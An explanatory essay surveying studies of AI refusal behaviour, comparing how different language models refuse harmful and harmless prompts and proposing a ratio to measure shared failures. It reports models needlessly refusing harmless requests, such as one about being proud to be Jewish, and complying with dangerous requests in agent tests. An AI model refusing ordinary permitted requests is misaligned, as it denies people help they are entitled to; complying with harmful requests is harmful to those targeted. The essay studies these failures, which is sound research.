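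The figures for unsafe answers also depend on the judge. Scores from a second judge, Qwen 2.5 32B, correlated closely with the first judge's on refusals of harmless prompts (0.99) but much less on unsafe answers (0.36). One of the researchers reread 50 answers on which the judges disagreed and reports siding with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. These counts can't both be right, because they add up to 88 and the researcher could side with only one judge on each answer.

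Alibaba and DeepSeek each built a model in the table from the same base model, Qwen 2.5 32B, so any difference between the two must come from what the developers did after pretraining. Alibaba's assistant gave no unsafe answers to the harmful OR-Bench prompts, while DeepSeek's R1 32B, which was trained on answers from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, gave unsafe answers to 15.7% of them.

Newer models vary at least as much. In December 2026, Arena, the company behind the ChatBotArena leaderboard, tested 15 open-weight models as agents that can use tools. As the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), Arena picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and ran each five times per model, in a sandbox with no internet access. On average, the models carried out the request in about 15% of runs. The rate was 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking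 Machines, and 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

Arena's results also suggest that a model's failures cluster on particular requests. If MiniMax's model had the same 44.2% chance of complying with each request on every run, it would have complied with 95% of them at least once in five runs (1 − 0.558⁵ = 0.95). It actually complied with 68%, and refused the remaining third or so every time. Comparing the lists of requests that two models failed on, rather than their average rates, would show whether they fail alike.

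The same limitation applies to the Safety Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines five tests into a single score for each of 56 models. The score covers both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals.

The first version of the index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out subjects such as bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement. Models probably differ more on those subjects, because their developers have more room to disagree. Artificial Analysis tests open models without a separate safety filter but tests commercial models through their developers' services, where a filter may cause some of the refusals. A high score for a commercial model may therefore be weak evidence about its training data.

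### Weak spots in common

Models with very different scores can still be weak on the same subjects. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, collected scores for eight developers' models on AIR-Bench, a refusal test based on regulations and company policies. The scores ranged from 0.40 for xAI's Grok 4 to 0.93 for OpenAI's GPT-5. Seven of the eight models scored lowest on system and operational risks, one of the test's four categories, but GPT-5 scored highest there.

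*Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found that safety scores varied more by subject than by model. The models' average scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%. Averaged over all the models, the score was 95.7% for misinformation and 24.3% for privacy and impersonation.

Such gaps could come from shared training data or from the tests themselves. A test may contain especially hard prompts on one subject, or count answers as failures even though most developers consider them acceptable.

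Al Hasan and Biswas report another shared weakness, which is that models give unsafe answers more often to prompts about disabled people than to prompts about racial and religious groups. The highest rate they found was 9%, for Airavata on prompts about mental disability. Some of their examples don't fit the pattern. DeepSeek-R1 7B, for instance, did worst on prompts about Jewish people, although it answered only 0.6% of them unsafely. Al Hasan and Biswas think safety datasets may contain too few examples of abuse aimed at disability, but acknowledge that they can't verify this from the models' behaviour.

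Models also needlessly refuse prompts about some groups more often than others. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16% of harmless ToxiGen prompts that mentioned Jewish people, about twice its overall rate. This resembles the bias in GPT-2 after training on HH-RLHF, but Meta has not said whether it used that dataset for Llama 3.1.

### Different words for no

Models often refuse in recognisably different words. *Self and Cross-Model Distillation for LLMs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on 510 harmful or otherwise unsuitable prompts and recorded how the answers began. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 began about half of their answers with "I'm sorry". Claude 3 Opus began 58% of its answers with "I apologize", and the three Llama 3 models began 54% to 63% of theirs with "I cannot". Claude was the most repetitive, with three openings accounting for 93% of its answers.

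Such habits can come from training on another model's answers. Vicuna, an early open assistant, was Meta's first Llama model fine-tuned on saved ChatGPT conversations. It opened 50% to 59% of its answers with "I'm sorry", an opening OpenAI's models also used, and another 21% to 24% with "As an AI language model".

However, the wording of refusals is weak evidence of whether two models refuse the same requests, since they can refuse the same request in different words or use the same stock apology for different requests.

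### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known evidence that models are becoming alike comes from open-ended requests, such as writing a slogan. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers to each of 100 such requests from over 70 models, and describes 25 of the models in detail. It used embeddings to measure how similar answers to the same request were, with a maximum score of 1.

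Each model tended to repeat itself. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with a Qwen model and 0.81 with GPT-4o. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page.

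Two answers to the same request can have a similarity of 0.8 even when they express different ideas. Sensible answers to the same request share a subject and often a format, which raises their similarity well above the 0.1 to 0.2 typical of answers to unrelated requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that express different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as one that calls time a river and another that calls it a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

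Some of the effect remained under this stricter comparison. In one of the original tests, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, about two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also reread 2,150 of the original metaphors about time and found a river in 90% of them. This may not be peculiar to language models, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Nobody has a good sample of human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

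Jiang and colleagues say it is unclear why different models write similar text. They suggest that developers may share data sources or train on text written by other models, but they did no causal analysis. They also did not measure refusals, and models that write similar slogans can still differ in which requests they treat as harmful.

### What could make models refuse alike?

The best evidence that shared safety data makes models refuse alike comes from the controlled experiments on one-billion-parameter models. The results are hard to apply to released models because few developers name their safety datasets.

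A shared teacher model could have a similar effect even if the prompts differ. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on 50 answers from Claude 3 Opus, repeated 50 times. Llama 3 8B Instruct opened 60% of its answers with "I cannot" before training and 89% with "I apologize" afterwards. Vicuna 13B changed in the same way. The three models' refusal rates rose from 85–88% to about 93%, close to Claude's 94.5%.

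This shows that a teacher's wording spreads easily, but it is weaker evidence that the teacher's decisions about what to refuse also spread. Both Claude and the model being trained already refused the 50 training prompts, which came from the same 510 prompts that Li and colleagues used for testing. Training the models on their own refusals, reworded to start with one fixed phrase, also raised refusal rates in most cases, to as much as 91%, so some of the increase would probably have happened with any extra training on refusals. The experiment also didn't measure whether the models came to refuse the same requests as Claude.

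Another possible source of similar refusals is the text used in pretraining. Chatbot conversations have spread across the web since late 2022, so newer base models may have learned from other companies' refusals before their own developers added any safety data. When given 100 harmful requests in a chat format, the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. The Qwen and Gemma base models often worded their refusals as an assistant would.

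Chatbot transcripts can't be the only explanation, because LLaMA 1 also refused about half of the requests and its training data predates ChatGPT. Its refusals were short and blunt, often with a statement that it didn't understand or couldn't help. Pythia 12B, also trained on older data, refused 13%. Ordinary web pages contain many sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that". The chat format matters too, since a polite assistant is likely to turn down a criminal request. When the request followed a description of a helpful and polite assistant, Pythia refused every time, though its reply was often that it didn't understand.

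Newer base models may also have been trained on more than web text. Alibaba added instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models to Qwen 2's pretraining data, and Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. Each of these choices could affect refusals even if the web data contained no chatbot transcripts.

Later training can easily undo whatever a base model learns about refusing. LLaMA, for example, complied with most malicious instructions after Bianchi and colleagues fine-tuned it without safety data. Pretraining may therefore be a better explanation of why models learn to refuse easily than of which requests a finished assistant refuses.

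Models may also refuse alike because their developers aim at the same tests. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count by Röttger and colleagues, who found that only 12 of 102 safety tests published since 2018 had been used on leading models by March 2024. If developers adjust their data until their models pass the same dozen tests, the models should agree on the kinds of prompt in those tests and differ more on other prompts.

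Some results fit this prediction. The cloud company Ubicloud compared Claude with three open models on well-known safety tests. Kimi and Nemotron 3 Ultra came within 1.4 points of Claude's average, and three of the four models refused 96% to 99% of HarmBench prompts. Arena wrote a new test from users' conversations and found a much wider range of results. However, Arena tested agents and a different set of models. Models may also agree on HarmBench simply because most of its requests are plainly harmful.

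It is also unclear how many tests developers have in common. Kaiyom and colleagues found that developers usually report a narrow and idiosyncratic selection, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that leading models rarely come with results on responsible-AI tests. Developers may run the tests without publishing the scores. Even if they run the same ones, the effect of shared tests would be hard to separate from that of shared datasets, because collections such as STAR-1 and UltraSafety include prompts taken from tests.

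Finally, models may represent harmful requests in similar ways internally, even if they learned to refuse from different data. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) found in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* that one Llama model's refusals of harmful requests followed a common internal pattern, while its needless refusals varied with the task. Because the study covered only one model, it can't show whether others share that pattern.

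### Algorithmic monoculture

Similarity between models matters because people often turn to a second system when the first one fails them. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations use the same algorithm to make decisions. If every employer screens applicants with the same program, a person it wrongly rejects will not get an interview anywhere. If employers use different programs, another employer might interview that person.

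*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to different systems that share a component, such as training data. The paper uses the term "systemic failure" for cases where every system fails the same person. The concern is realistic in hiring, where about 700 companies were using the screening vendor HireVue by 2021.

For a chatbot, the closest equivalent is a harmless message that every model refuses. In Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. The user can switch to another assistant, but that won't help if every assistant learned the same association from the same data.

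The effect on harmful requests is less obvious, because an attacker needs only one model to comply. Suppose three models each comply with 10 of 100 harmful requests. An attacker can get help with 30 requests if the models comply with different ones, but only 10 if they comply with the same ones. Differences between models help an attacker who can choose among them, while similarity helps one who has found a single trick and wants to use it on many products. Similarity also makes one model less useful for checking another's answers.

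### Measuring shared failures

Bommasani and colleagues measure this with a ratio. For individuals, it is

H = share of cases in which every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates.

The denominator is the share expected if the systems failed independently. A ratio of 1 therefore means systemic failures are as common as expected by chance, and a higher ratio means they are more common.

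Suppose two models are asked the same 100 harmless questions, and one refuses 10 while the other refuses 20. If their refusals were independent, both would be expected to refuse 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 of the questions, or two. If both refuse eight, then H, the observed rate of shared refusals divided by the expected rate, is 0.08/0.02 = 4.

The ratio can also compare groups. Suppose half of the questions mention a religion, and each of two models refuses 10% of those and 2% of the rest, for an overall rate of 6%. The expected share of questions that both models refuse is 0.1² = 0.01 for those that mention a religion and 0.02² = 0.0004 for the rest, for an average of 0.0052. Dividing this by 0.06² = 0.0036 gives 1.44. The models have the same bias, even if they don't refuse the same individual questions.

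To test whether shared data raises the ratio, Bommasani and colleagues trained small prediction models on records about people, such as US census data. Each model had a different task, such as predicting whether someone was employed or had health insurance. In one version of the experiment, all the models learned from the same people's records, while in the other, each learned from the records of different people, drawn at random from the same dataset.

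Sharing the records generally produced a higher ratio across three datasets and four types of model, though in some cases the ratio was the same or lower. The error rates were almost the same in both versions, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the effect. Shared failures were also more concentrated on individuals than on racial groups, so a study that compares only groups could overlook people whom every system fails.

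Sharing a pretrained model had less predictable effects. In tests on photographs of celebrities, systems built on one shared model had fewer failures in common than systems trained from scratch, the opposite of what Bommasani and colleagues had expected. In tests on text, all the systems started from the same pretrained model, and how much their failures overlapped depended on how they adapted it. These experiments support the general idea that shared data can make systems fail in the same cases, but they used classifiers, so they do not show how large the effect is for refusals.

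### Applying the measure to refusals

Researchers would need per-prompt results from models that all answered the same prompts. They could start with the replication package that Al Hasan and Biswas published for their audit. But the audit collected only one answer per prompt, and Arena's results show that a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Collecting several answers per prompt would separate consistent failures from occasional ones.

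Needless refusals and harmful compliance would each need their own ratio, because they affect different people. Needless refusals are the better place to start, because judges agree about them. Harmful compliance is so rare in many models that a few labelling errors could dominate the result. If two models never give an unsafe answer, but a judge mislabels both models' replies to the same 2 prompts out of 1,000, the ratio is 0.002/0.002² = 500.

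Ratios should be compared only between pairs of models with similar refusal rates, because the highest possible ratio depends on those rates. It is 2 when both models refuse half of the prompts and 10 when both refuse 10%. The prompts should also be new, because prompts that resemble a public dataset would exaggerate the similarity between models trained on it.

Even a high ratio would not reveal the cause, since some harmless questions sound dangerous enough that almost any model would refuse them. Researchers would have to compare models that share safety data with models that don't, which they can do using Ai2's Tülu 3 8B. It almost certainly shares its safety prompts with OLMo 2 7B, which has a different base model, and it shares its base model with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B assistant, which was fine-tuned differently. If Tülu 3's needless refusals overlap more with OLMo 2's than with those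 of Meta's assistant, fine-tuning probably matters more than pretraining. Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 also share much of their other fine-tuning data, so isolating the effect of the safety data would still require retraining one of them with a different safety dataset.
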